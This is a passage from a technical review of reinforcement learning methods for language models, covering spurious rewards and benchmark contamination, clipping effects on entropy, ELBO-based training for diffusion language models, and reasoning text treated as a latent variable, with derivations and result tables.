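They also found that much of the apparent gain from training only restored accuracy that the base model already had without the chat template. The template wraps each problem in the markers of a conversation. The base model had not learned to use this format and was much less accurate with it.

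The original experiments had a similar result. On the AIME 2024 math competition, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 10.2 points and true rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model, the gains from spurious rewards mostly disappeared. Contamination would explain this, though the estimates are rough because each competition has only 30 problems.

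But memorized answers can't fully explain the results. Shao and colleagues found that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in common benchmark problems, so it had also learned how to solve problems of that form. It stopped using code when they rewrote the story around the numbers. Familiar wording may therefore trigger a useful method as well as a memorized answer. Random arithmetic problems trigger neither, so the test on new problems can't distinguish the two effects.

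Gains in Llama and QwQ models don't rule out contamination as the explanation, though Chen and colleagues say they do. QwQ also comes from the Qwen team, and the same paper reports contamination on MATH-500 in both the base model and the teacher of the improved Llama. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the layers in which random rewards activate memorized answers. But it counts a problem as leaked if the model gets it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes much of what an independent test would have to show.

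Contamination and clipping bias may both be right, since they explain different parts of the result. Contamination can explain why a model scores better once it relies more on its habits, but not why a random reward would strengthen those habits. Clipping bias could explain the strengthening, and it should also occur in Llama, where the strengthened habits don't help. Together, the experiments show that training on random rewards can raise a benchmark score by bringing out abilities the model already has. They don't show that clipping is necessary for this or that it reliably improves accuracy.

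A gain on Qwen2.5-Math is weak evidence that a new reward works unless the same training with random rewards gives a clearly smaller gain. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random-reward runs as a control, along with tests on other model families.

### Clipping and entropy

The effect of clipping on policy entropy is better established than its effect on accuracy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the two limits separately. Compared with an unclipped update, the upper limit can lower entropy by keeping a rare token from becoming common, while the lower limit can raise it by keeping a rare token from disappearing.

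To derive the signs, they use the *surprisal* of a token, −log of its probability. The entropy H is the average surprisal. For a small natural-gradient step with random rewards, the change in entropy is proportional to

p_low (s_low − H) − p_high (s_high − H)

Here p_low is the probability that the next token has a ratio below the lower limit, and s_low is the average surprisal of such tokens. The other two symbols are the same quantities for tokens with ratios above the upper limit. With true rewards, the expression also has a term for the unclipped update, and the surprisals are weighted by the advantages.

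The signs therefore depend on whether the clipped tokens are more surprising than average. Suppose one token has probability 0.9 and ten others have 0.01 each, which gives an entropy of 0.56 nats. The common token can't reach the upper limit, since that would take a probability of 1.08, so only rare tokens can be above it. Their surprisal is about 4.6 nats, far above the entropy, so upper clipping lowers entropy. Doubling one rare token's probability to 0.02 would raise the entropy to 0.59, and the upper limit holds back changes like this.

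If all tokens are equally likely, every surprisal equals the entropy H and both terms vanish. Park and colleagues confirmed this by training a randomly initialized model, whose entropy stayed roughly constant. The bias thus depends on the concentrated predictions that language models learn in pretraining.

The proof covers only states in which one token has nearly all the probability, which means at least about 98.7% for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a small step. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the top token had at least 99% of the probability in 63% of states before training and in 86% after 360 steps. The theorem therefore applies to most states, but in those states the next token is almost certain, and most of the entropy is in the others. The proof also assumes a separate parameter for every token in every state and a single update from one sampled token.

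Park and colleagues filled part of this gap with an experiment on a real network, a 3-billion-parameter model. They gave the model one ordinary update with true rewards, then copied it along with its optimizer state. They gave each copy the same second update, changing only which limits were active. The lower limit raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006 and the upper limit lowered it by about 0.0015, whether or not the other limit was active. This is strong evidence for the direction of each effect, though it covers only one update.

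In longer runs with random rewards and both clipping limits set to 0.2, the upper limit had the larger effect and entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. This may be partly because the upper limit is closer to a ratio of 1 on a logarithmic scale. Chen and colleagues also found that entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, though they disagree with Shao and colleagues about accuracy.

Chen and colleagues show why unclipped training isn't neutral either. With only two possible answers, random updates raise entropy on average if the more likely answer has a probability above 0.824 and lower it if the probability is below that. The effect is proportional to the square of the step size, so it doesn't appear in a first-order calculation. They estimated a similar quantity for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 training problems, and 358 were in the range where entropy should rise.

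Lower entropy doesn't necessarily mean better answers. Chen and colleagues saw accuracy improve in some runs while entropy rose and get worse in others while it fell, although Park and colleagues suggest that random rewards change reasoning by lowering entropy. Concentrating a policy on its most likely answers helps if those answers are right, but it can make mistakes more frequent on hard problems, where they are often wrong.

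### Raising or removing the upper limit

True rewards also reduce entropy, because they make wrong lines of reasoning less likely. Combined with upper clipping, this can lead to *entropy collapse*, in which the model gives nearly the same answer every time and so explores little. DAPO, a training system that Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025, sets the upper limit further from 1 than the lower limit. According to Park and colleagues, DAPO's developers found that this reduced entropy collapse, and many later methods adopted the change.

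A slightly higher limit matters because its effect compounds over batches. If clipping held every ratio strictly within its range, a token with probability 0.02 could reach at most 0.12 after ten batches with an upper limit of 1.2, and at most 0.28 with a limit of 1.3. The choice of limit hardly affects common tokens.

Park and colleagues tested more extreme versions on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with true rewards, removing one limit at a time. They did three training runs for each setting and evaluated the models on four mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the averages over the benchmarks and the standard deviations between runs.

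| Clipping | At least one of 32 answers correct | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5% ± 2.7 | 38.0% ± 1.0 |
| No lower limit | 50.2% ± 4.7 | 35.6% ± 1.8 |
| No upper limit | 58.5% ± 2.6 | 38.2% ± 3.1 |

Removing the upper limit made the model more likely to find a correct answer in 32 attempts but didn't make a typical attempt more accurate. In a separate comparison of 15 combinations of limits on a smaller model, higher entropy was associated with more success over 32 attempts but had no clear relation to average accuracy. Higher entropy seems to preserve a wider range of solutions, which is useful for further training or when a checker can pick out the right answer, but of little use to someone who needs a single good answer.

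Removing the upper limit can also raise entropy too much. On MATH-500 alone, average accuracy was 75.6% with both limits, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points between runs, and 71.8% without the upper limit, with a standard deviation of 11.0 points. With random rewards, which don't lower entropy themselves, removing the upper limit made entropy rise throughout training.

Removing clipping entirely is riskier still. When Chen and colleagues did this with the Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but at around step 150 the gradients exploded and accuracy fell sharply. The model wrote answers of up to 8,192 tokens, twice the limit for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Chen and colleagues note that long answers are one of the main reasons for using clipping.

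## Diffusion language models: pushing down a lower bound

PPO and GRPO compare how likely the new and old policies are to write each answer. A language model that writes from left to right can calculate this probability exactly by multiplying its token probabilities. A *diffusion language model* can't, so reinforcement learning usually uses the ELBO instead of the answer's log-probability. Training then raises the ELBO of good answers and lowers that of bad ones, but lowering a bad answer's ELBO doesn't necessarily make that answer less likely.

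### Writing by filling in blanks

A *masked diffusion model* learns to predict hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. The training program draws a masking rate t between 0 and 1, then replaces each token with a mask symbol with probability t. To write an answer, the model starts with only masks after the prompt. At each step it predicts every hidden token, keeps a few predictions and masks the rest again. In most experiments below, the open model LLaDA-8B writes 256 tokens in 128 steps, keeping the two predictions it is most confident about at each step.

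A diffusion language model can write the same answer in many orders. If it fills one position at a time, a 256-token answer has 256! orders, or about 10⁵⁰⁷. When the order is random, the probability of the answer is its probability given each order, averaged over all orders. *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) says the exact log-likelihood is intractable because it requires this sum over all possible paths.

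The order is thus a latent variable, and the ELBO averages the logs of these probabilities instead of taking the log of their average. An equivalent formula needs no orders at all:

ELBO = average of (1/t) × Σ log p(hidden token | visible tokens)

The average is over masking rates and random masks, and the sum is over the hidden tokens. Pretraining also maximizes this objective. Reinforcement learning estimates it from a few randomly masked copies of each answer, each requiring one run of the network. If pretraining were perfect, an answer would have the same probability whatever order its tokens were unmasked in, and the gap would be zero.

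### Lowering the ELBO of a bad answer

Suppose a two-token answer has probability 0.8 in one order and 0.2 in the other, as in the earlier two-value example. Its true probability is 0.5 and its ELBO is −0.916. The answer is wrong, so training lowers the ELBO. Cutting the 0.2 to 0.002 lowers the ELBO to −3.219, but the true probability falls only to 0.401. The bound fell by 2.30 nats, of which 0.22 came from a lower log-probability and 2.08 from a wider gap. Training could keep pushing the 0.002 toward zero, which would send the bound to minus infinity, and the model would still write the wrong answer 40% of the time.

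*DiPOD* (Jiang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) calls this "cheating", because training can lower the ELBO by damaging the diffusion model, so that different orders no longer agree with each other, instead of making the answer less likely. The damage also affects good answers, because once the gap is large, part of the ELBO's gradient comes from the gap for them too.

### The sandwiched policy gradient

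Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2025), in *SPG*, use a lower bound for answers with a positive advantage and an upper bound for those with a negative one. If w is the probability of the answer in a given order, then for any β ≥ 1

average of log w ≤ log p(x) ≤ (1/β) log(average of w^β)

The right-hand inequality holds because raising numbers to a power before averaging gives the large ones more weight. Multiplying an upper bound by a negative advantage turns it into a lower bound, so the whole objective stays below the sum of advantage times log-probability. The table shows both bounds for the example, with β = 2.

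| Probabilities in the two orders | True probability | Lower bound | True log-probability | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.500 | −0.916 | −0.693 | −0.539 |
| 0.8 and 0.002 | 0.401 | −3.219 | −0.914 | −0.570 |
| 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.300 | −1.263 | −1.204 | −1.151 |

The second row looks like by far the best way to suppress the answer when measured by the lower bound, but the upper bound correctly shows that it is hardly an improvement and that halving the 0.8 is much better.

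A toy example in the paper's appendix, where answers consist of two tokens, each A or B, shows the same thing through gradients. For the first token of AA, let a be the probability of A when the second token is visible, and b when both are hidden. The lower bound contains ½(log a + log b), whose slopes in a and b are 1/(2a) and 1/(2b). The upper bound contains (1/β) log[(a^β + b^β)/2], whose slopes are a^(β−1)/(a^β + b^β) and b^(β−1)/(a^β + b^β). At a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the lower bound's slopes are 0.63 and 2.5, while the upper bound's slopes for β = 2 are 1.18 and 0.29. Lowering the lower bound therefore mostly reduces the probability that is already small. For good answers this is an advantage, because raising the lower bound mostly increases the smaller probability.

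For longer answers, Wang and colleagues derive an upper bound that treats each token separately and adds a constant. They leave out the constant, which doesn't change the gradient because the constant doesn't depend on the model's parameters. But the constant grows without limit as the number of denoising steps increases, and what remains isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound for the small values of β they use. For example, suppose a model writes AA with probability 0.9 × 0.9 in one order and 0.1 × 0.1 in the other. The true probability is their average, 0.41, but with β = 1 the formula averages each position separately and gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The formula can fall below the true probability in this way only when the orders disagree, which is also when the gap is large.

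The upper bound is also hard to estimate. Its logarithm is outside the average, so an estimate from a few samples is too low on average, and the experiments used two masked copies per answer. In the table's first row, an estimate of the upper bound from two random orders averages −0.728, which is below the true log-probability of −0.693. For these reasons, the version that worked best replaces the upper bound with an equal mixture of the upper and lower bounds. Wang and colleagues prove that the best mixture has a less noisy gradient than either bound alone, though they fix the weight at one half. The mixture is no longer guaranteed to be a bound on the answer's log-probability.

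### How much the choice of bound contributes

Wang and colleagues trained LLaDA-8B on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH-500 (competition mathematics), Countdown (combining three numbers to reach a target) and 4 × 4 Sudoku. With 256-token answers, the mixture beat the best earlier reinforcement learning method by 3.6 points on GSM8K, 2.6 on MATH-500, 18.4 on Countdown and 27.0 on Sudoku. The table compares runs that differ only in how they treat bad answers.

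| 256-token answers, accuracy in % | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 82.5 | 37.4 | 52.3 | 67.0 |
| SPG, ignoring bad answers | 79.0 | 32.2 | 48.1 | 82.9 |
| SPG, lower bound for bad answers | 82.8 | 37.6 | 66.0 | 89.4 |
| SPG, upper bound for bad answers | 83.8 | 37.6 | 71.5 | 87.1 |
| SPG, mixture for bad answers | 86.1 | 40.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |

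On Countdown and Sudoku, the method beat the earlier ones by 13.7 and 22.4 points even with the lower bound, the "wrong" one for bad answers, so most of these large gains don't come from the upper bound. On the mathematics problems, nearly all of the small gain came from the mixture. Averaged over answers of 128, 256 and 512 tokens, the mixture's lead over the lower bound ranged from 1.0 points on MATH-500 to 7.6 on Sudoku. Wang and colleagues chose the training checkpoint with the best test accuracy, so a lead of one or two points is weak evidence.

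Ignoring bad answers did much more harm than pushing down their lower bound. On Countdown, it lowered accuracy by 21.6 points on average over the three lengths. A related experiment raised all the advantages until none was negative, so that training only pushed the ELBO up. This avoids pushing down a lower bound, but average accuracy on Countdown was only 25.4% with REINFORCE and 31.6% with GRPO, against 69.9% for the mixture. Wang and colleagues suggest that lowering the probability of bad answers keeps the model exploring, a benefit lost when all advantages are positive.

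The choice of which tokens to mask also had a large effect. LLaDA generates text in blocks of 32 tokens, so during generation the blocks before the current one are complete and the blocks after it are fully masked. When Wang and colleagues masked the training copies in this pattern instead of at random, average accuracy on Countdown rose from 62.8% to 69.9% with the mixture and from 45.4% to 69.3% with the upper bound.

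### Keeping the gap closed

Jiang and colleagues object that bounding the objective from the correct side doesn't make its gradient correct. While the bounds are loose, SPG's training steps can point in the wrong direction, even if fully maximizing its objective leads to the best policy. They tested this in a two-token model small enough to compute every probability exactly. The gap grew substantially during training with FPO, which uses the ELBO for all answers. With SPG it grew less but was still substantial.

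Their remedy is *self-distillation*, in which the model trains on its own answers by maximizing their ELBO. No distribution gives these answers a higher average log-probability than the model that generated them, so the ELBO can reach its maximum only if the gap closes and the distribution of answers stays the same. This step resembles the E-step of EM. Jiang and colleagues prove that if self-distillation gets within ε of the best ELBO, a small enough policy update raises the expected reward unless the gradient of that reward is already of order √ε. The square root appears because a smooth gap of at most ε can't have a slope much larger than √ε.

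Running self-distillation to the end before each update would take too long, so in practice the method adds 0.05 times the ELBO of every sampled answer to the objective. The table gives accuracy in percent for LLaDA-8B.

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO | 81.5 | 36.6 | 12.5 | 6.9 |
| FPO with the ELBO term | 83.2 | 37.0 | 75.4 | 25.8 |
| SPG | 84.2 | 37.8 | 52.0 | 25.1 |
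| SPG with the ELBO term | 84.9 | 40.0 | 80.1 | 97.6 |

Apart from clipping, adding this term to FPO is the same as adding 0.05 to every advantage. Wang and colleagues tried a larger shift of this kind and it failed, but this one leaves most bad answers with a negative advantage.

The gains on Countdown and Sudoku are very large, but the SPG baseline is unstable. SPG scored 52.0% on Countdown in this comparison and 70.7% in its own paper, and Jiang and colleagues say that results can differ substantially between random seeds. The two papers' Sudoku scores aren't comparable, because the SPG paper put three solved examples in the prompt. Jiang and colleagues measured the gap directly only in the two-token model, so the extra term may help LLaDA by closing the gap, but it could also stabilize training in some other way.

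### Splitting the ELBO by token

Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, instead attribute the fault to splitting the ELBO into one term per token and treating each term as that token's log-probability. Earlier methods did this because GRPO needs a probability ratio for each token. The sum of the terms is a lower bound on the sequence's log-probability, but a single term is neither a bound nor the log of a conditional probability.

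Their method, ESPO, treats the whole answer as one action with one ratio:

ratio = exp[(new ELBO − old ELBO) / number of tokens]

Dividing by the length is essential. If each of 256 tokens contributes 0.1 nats to the change, the ratio is over 100 billion without the division and 1.11 with it.

The ESPO paper compared four variants on Sudoku. The two that predicted each token without seeing the rest of the answer learned little. Splitting the ELBO by token worked at first, but training then collapsed. Using the ELBO of the whole answer led to fast and stable learning. This is good evidence that the way a method uses the ELBO can decide whether training succeeds, but it doesn't test the sign problem, because ESPO uses the lower bound for both good and bad answers.

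ESPO nevertheless did better than SPG on three of four tasks in a comparison in *GDSD* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which combines the paper's own runs with published figures. The table gives the averages over three answer lengths on LLaDA-8B.

| Accuracy in % | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPG | 84.2 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 82.4 |
| ESPO | 82.4 | 39.5 | 81.0 | 86.0 |
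| GDSD | 85.4 | 40.6 | 83.1 | 89.4 |
| GDSD with centring | 84.0 | 40.1 | 80.4 | 91.0 |

ESPO avoided the difficulty we would expect if the sign problem were the main obstacle. One possible reason is clipping, which stops training from lowering a bad answer's ELBO further once the ratio falls below the lower limit.

### Training on one distribution and sampling from another

Tang and colleagues blame *training-inference mismatch*, a difference between the policy whose probabilities training uses and the policy that writes the answers. Part of the mismatch is the gap between the ELBO and the log-probability, and the rest comes from the decoder. The ELBO bounds the probability of an answer under random orders, but in practice the model works block by block and fills in the highest-confidence tokens first. In the two-order example, suppose the decoder always uses the order that gives the answer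 probability 0.8. Cutting the answer's probability under the other order from 0.2 to 0.002 then has no effect on how often the model writes it. A tighter bound would not fix this, because even the exact log-probability under random orders would describe a different distribution from the one the decoder samples from.

Their method, *guided denoiser self-distillation* (GDSD), does without probability ratios for whole answers. It starts from a known result about maximizing reward with a KL penalty, which is that the best new policy multiplies the old probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its advantage. GDSD applies this to the network's predictions for hidden tokens. Leaving out a further penalty that keeps the model close to a fixed reference model, it minimizes the average of

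[log(new prediction / old prediction) − ψA]²

where A is the advantage and ψ sets the strength. For a bad answer with ψA = −1, the target is to reduce the prediction's probability to 37% of its old value. If training goes past that, the loss pushes back, whereas the plain ELBO objective would keep pushing down.

On Dream-7B, another open diffusion model, GDSD clearly outperformed ESPO, but much of the improvement came from an additional step called *centring*. Centring subtracts the average log-probability over the vocabulary at each position to remove an unknown constant from the target. On Countdown, ESPO averaged 66.8%, GDSD 67.5% and GDSD with centring 83.5%. On Sudoku, the figures were 71.8%, 81.3% and 91.4%. The experiments show that a method can do without the ELBO as a stand-in for the log-probability, but GDSD also changes the shape of the loss, so removing the ELBO may not be what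 caused the gains.

A more direct way to avoid the mismatch is to record the order in which the model wrote an answer. Each step's probability is then known, so no bound is needed. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that the resulting policy gradient is exact only if it accounts for the choice of which tokens to mask again. An earlier method omitted this choice, and including it greatly improved performance.

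The drawback is that training has to go back through every step. Wang and colleagues tried a method of this kind, which took 7.5 minutes per update on MATH-500, compared with 0.6 for SPG. It averaged 46.1% on Countdown, while SPG reached 67.1% with the lower bound for all answers. So a method without a gap can still perform worse than one that pushes down a lower bound.

### Separating bias from noise

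An estimated ELBO can mislead training because the bound is loose or because the estimate is noisy. Using more masked copies reduces the noise but does not tighten the bound.

*DARE* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods in one codebase with shared settings and found no overall winner. SPG improved LLaDA-8B on mathematics, but on Countdown it scored 10.1%, below the untrained model's 16.8%. On Dream-7B it lowered accuracy from 77.2% to 59.4% on GSM8K and from 57.9% to 17.7% on the programming test HumanEval. Yang and colleagues attribute such collapses to noise in the ELBO estimate. This explanation is doubtful. They used 16 samples for methods that estimate the ELBO this way, yet the best method on Countdown, Coupled-GRPO, is by their own description a special case of the ELBO with two samples. The shared settings may also have suited SPG badly.

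The best evidence that noise in the ELBO estimate matters comes from image generators, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. In the experiments of *V-GRPO* (2026), simply putting the ELBO into GRPO made training unstable. The loss depends strongly on how much noise the program adds to an image before the network tries to remove it, so the estimates for two images with different noise levels can differ for reasons unrelated to the images. *V-GRPO* therefore uses the same noise for all images from one prompt and spreads the noise levels evenly over the whole range. Neither change affects the average of the estimate, so the bound is as loose as before.

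With a new weighting of the loss and limits on the update size, the method reached an average reward of 1.45 on the image model FLUX.1-dev, compared with 1.41 in the same number of steps for the best method based on recorded denoising paths. The new weighting also changes the surrogate, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of noise.

Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, varied the loss, the likelihood estimate and the sampling method separately on another image model. The likelihood estimate mattered most, and the ELBO did better than estimates from recorded paths under several losses. Their method raised the score on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, from 0.24 to 0.95 with 4.6 times less computation than a path-based method. It gives images with below-average rewards a negative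 weight and uses the ELBO for them too, so the sign problem didn't prevent good results. But image models don't choose which tokens to fill in first, so these findings may not carry over to text. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, describes two methods for text that also try to reduce noise. One replaces part of the random sampling with fixed choices, and the other allows more samples per answer.

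The clearest evidence of bias comes from the two-token model, where Jiang and colleagues could compute the gap exactly and saw it grow. For full-size language models, the closest test is Wang and colleagues' comparison of bounds for bad answers, which kept the number of samples fixed. The mixture of bounds scored 1.0 to 7.6 points higher than the lower bound, but it also produced smaller and steadier gradients than either bound alone, so its lead could come from less bias, less noise or both.

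## Reasoning text treated as a hidden variable

An ordinary language model can reach the same answer through many *chains of thought*, the reasoning text it writes before the answer, just as a diffusion model can write the same answer in many orders. For a fixed question with reference answer a, let p(z) be the probability that the model writes thought z, and p(a|z) the probability that it then answers a. Then p(a), the probability of the reference answer, is the sum of p(z)p(a|z) over all thoughts, and the target is log p(a). Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model when a program confirms its final answer, which works for a number but rarely for a page-long proof. Training can aim at log p(a) for both, because a model can compute the probability of any reference text after a given thought. However, summing over every possible thought is infeasible, so training again needs a bound.

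### JEPO's bound and its two gradient terms

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, apply Jensen's inequality to this sum:

average of log p(a|z) ≤ log p(a)

The average is over thoughts the model writes. JEPO maximizes the left-hand side, which is the ELBO with the prior p(z) as the approximate posterior. Here, using the prior only means that the model writes its thoughts without seeing the answer, as it must in use, although in a VAE it would be posterior collapse. The gap is the KL divergence from p(z) to the posterior p(z|a).

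Differentiating the bound gives two terms:

average of [log p(a|z) × ∇log p(z) + ∇log p(a|z)]

The gradient of JEPO's bound has two terms. The first is REINFORCE with log p(a|z) as the reward, where a is the reference answer and z is the thought, which makes helpful thoughts more common. The second is supervised training on the reference answer with a thought in front of it. To reduce noise, JEPO subtracts the average reward of the other thoughts for the same question from each thought's reward.

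The exact gradient of log p(a) also has a supervised term, but averages it over p(z|a) instead of p(z). In the earlier two-value example, suppose the values are equally likely thoughts, and model A gives the reference answer with probability 0.8 after the first and 0.2 after the second. The exact gradient puts 80% of the supervised weight on the first thought and 20% on the second, while the bound's gradient puts half on each. The bound's gradient therefore pushes the model harder than the exact gradient does to give the reference answer after a bad thought. Tang and colleagues found that a small weight on the supervised term worked best for short mathematical answers. They suspect that a large weight makes the model memorize answers regardless of the thought.

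The bound is tight when every thought the model might write gives the answer the same probability. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLP* that a model that ignores its thoughts meets this condition. Model B ignores its thoughts and scores higher than model A on the bound (−0.799 against −0.916), although B's true log-probability is lower.

The two-value example fixed the probability of each latent value at 1/2, but a language model can learn which thoughts to write. If model A always wrote its first thought, the bound and the target would both be log 0.8 = −0.223, better than either model's score. Starting from A, the bound rises if the model learns to write better thoughts or to ignore them. It rises by 0.69 over the whole distance toward better thoughts, and at an initial rate of 0.41 toward ignoring them. Which way training goes depends on which change the network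 learns more easily. A small gap alone doesn't show whether the thoughts are useless or all equally good.

RLP applies a similar bound in pretraining, where the model writes a thought before predicting the next token of ordinary text. The reward is the token's log-probability after the thought minus the log-probability that a slowly updated copy of the model gives it without a thought. A thought the model ignores should therefore earn about zero, and Hatamizadeh and colleagues intend the copy's lag to discourage reward hacking. But the copy's log-probability is the same for every thought at a given position. RLP trains on the difference between each thought's reward and the average reward at that position, so that term cancels out of the update.

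RLP has a more substantial safeguard, because it updates the model only through the thought's tokens and has no supervised term. This removes the most direct way for the model to learn to ignore its thoughts, though the same weights still produce both thoughts and predictions. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, RLP raised the average score on a set of math and science benchmarks from 30.3% to 36.0%, compared with 30.9% for continued ordinary pretraining on the same tokens.

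### Several thoughts in one bound

JEPO's multi-sample version is the importance-weighted bound, which averages p(a|z) over n sampled thoughts before taking the logarithm. Its supervised term weights each thought by its share of the total p(a|z) in the sample. If the sample contains each of A's two thoughts once, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the same as in the exact gradient.

The reward for a thought becomes the log of the group's mean probability minus the log of the mean without that thought. A's two thoughts get rewards of +0.92 and −0.47, compared with +0.69 and −0.69 under the single-sample version, which averages over the group. So the multi-sample bound penalizes a bad thought less if another thought in the group succeeded.

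Tang and colleagues cite Rainforth and colleagues' work for the high variance of the first term. The central problem in that work is that the encoder's gradient vanishes as the bound tightens. But JEPO samples its thoughts from the prior, and log p(a) depends on the prior, so the average gradient generally doesn't vanish.

The multi-sample bound gave noticeably higher training accuracy on MATH for the same KL divergence from the starting model, when both versions used Llama 3.1 8B and four thoughts per question. Its value also correlated more strongly with accuracy. On test problems, it matched reinforcement learning with an answer checker, and it did slightly better with a 70-billion-parameter model, reaching about 70%. Raising n from 1 to 8 helped further, but that comparison also changes the number of samples per update.

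Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, found less difference. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH and on DeepScaleR, another set of math problems with short answers. In the table, "single" is the log-probability reward and "multi" is JEPO, both with four thoughts per question. Sampled accuracy is measured by drawing tokens at random from the model's distribution, and greedy accuracy by always taking the most likely token. The last two columns show the estimated gap in nats per answer token, calculated as the difference between log-probabilities based on 32 thoughts and on one.

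| | Greedy accuracy, single | Greedy, multi | Sampled accuracy, single | Sampled, multi | Gap, single | Gap, multi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 40.6% | 43.2% | 31.8% | 35.9% | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Qwen, MATH | 51.7% | 54.0% | 36.4% | 42.6% | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.9% | 28.2% | 15.6% | 19.2% | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 36.2% | 37.0% | 22.3% | 27.1% | 0.10 | 0.35 |

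Training on the looser, single-sample bound left a smaller gap in every case, as the theory predicts, because only that bound fully penalizes variation between thoughts. This apparently didn't hurt the target, log p(a), since the 32-thought estimate was the same or slightly better for the single-sample models, though 32 thoughts may still understate the other models' scores. Training on the tighter bound gave sampled accuracy 3.5 to 6.2 points higher, but no consistent advantage with greedy decoding. Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that JEPO's extra complexity wasn't worthwhile in their setting.

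### Thoughts that almost disappear

The same experiments included two datasets with long answers that no program could check. Alpaca contains general instructions and responses, and NuminaProof contains theorems and proofs. Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared these rewards:

- 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, apart from a small bonus for correct formatting (mathematics only)
- the probability of the reference answer, as in an earlier method, VeriFree
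- the average probability of its tokens, similar to another method, RLPR
- its log-probability, either in total or per token
- JEPO's group reward.

They also fine-tuned each model to give the reference answer directly, without a thought.

Log-probability rewards worked well on the mathematics problems. With 32 thoughts per question, they gave slightly higher greedy accuracy on MATH than the correctness reward did (43.3% against 42.7% for Llama, and 56.8% against 55.9% for Qwen). Sampled accuracy was much lower (34.7% against 41.4% for Llama), but the models assigned far higher probability to the reference answers. A probability reward is nearly the same whether an answer has probability 0.01 or 0, while a log-probability reward trains the model to avoid being confidently wrong.

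Thoughts became shorter early in training with log-probability rewards and then recovered, except on the long answers, where they shortened to almost nothing and stayed there. The table gives average lengths in tokens before and after training with four thoughts per question. The counts include formatting, so 5 tokens means no thought.

| | Before training | Probability | Average token probability | Log-probability | JEPO |
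|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 332 | 346 | 333 | 284 | 326 |
| Qwen, MATH | 222 | 447 | 381 | 327 | 363 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 343 | 349 | 351 | 421 | 323 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 216 | 423 | 397 | 430 | 437 |
| Llama, NuminaProof | 474 | 470 | 9 | 9 | 34 |
| Qwen, NuminaProof | 226 | 225 | 10 | 5 | 14 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 134 | 59 | 9 | 14 | 15 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 84 | 17 | 15 | 17 | 17 |

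Once the thoughts have shrunk to almost nothing, the log-probability method is nearly the same as ordinary fine-tuning, and its results match. On NuminaProof, the average log-probability per token for Llama was −1.1124 with log-probability rewards and −1.1127 with fine-tuning. For Qwen, the figures were −1.0174 and −1.0172. With the probability reward, thoughts on proofs stayed long only because the model learned nothing from it, since an exact match with a whole proof is so unlikely that the reward is practically zero.

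### Why the thoughts shrink

The gap isn't necessary for thoughts to collapse. They also disappeared when the reward was the average token probability, which contains no logarithm, so Jensen's inequality opens no gap. The probability reward has no gap either, because its average over thoughts is exactly p(a), and with it Qwen's thoughts on Alpaca still fell from 84 tokens to 17. JEPO's tighter bound didn't preserve thoughts either. Because a model without thoughts has no gap, the gap may add to the pressure toward collapse when the reward is a log-probability.

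Kwiatkowski and colleagues have a better-supported explanation for the initial drop in thought length. They sampled 1,000 thoughts for each of 100 problems from the untrained Llama model and found that longer thoughts for the same problem tended to give the reference answer a lower log-probability. Training rewards each thought relative to others for the same problem, so it initially favours short ones. On MATH, the correlation between length and plain probability was slightly positive, which fits the absence of a drop with that reward. Raising the answer's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand adds 6.9 to the log-probability reward but less than 0.001 to the probability reward.

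This doesn't explain why the thoughts never recover on long answers. One hypothesis is that long thoughts take longer to learn, because it is harder to tell which of their tokens helped. If so, forcing the model to keep its thoughts long should eventually help. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried a stronger KL penalty for moving away from the starting model and a penalty for every token below a minimum length. Both kept the thoughts longer but made the reference answers less likely. But the experiment may have been too short to show a benefit, and a length penalty doesn't make the thoughts any better.

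They also suspected that any thought hurts at first because the model isn't used to having one before the answer. To test this, they first trained Llama to give NuminaProof's reference answers after its own thoughts, without training the thoughts. In later reinforcement learning, the thoughts settled at 100 to 200 tokens instead of about 5, so unfamiliarity explains part of the collapse in length. But the likelihood only matched that of fine-tuning with the same amount of computation.

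Their last hypothesis is that the model can reason internally while it writes a long answer, but a short answer has too few tokens for this. A proof also spells out many of its steps, so a separate thought has less to add. Both ideas fit the difference between the datasets, but they test neither. Training on answers of intermediate length would help test them, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest.

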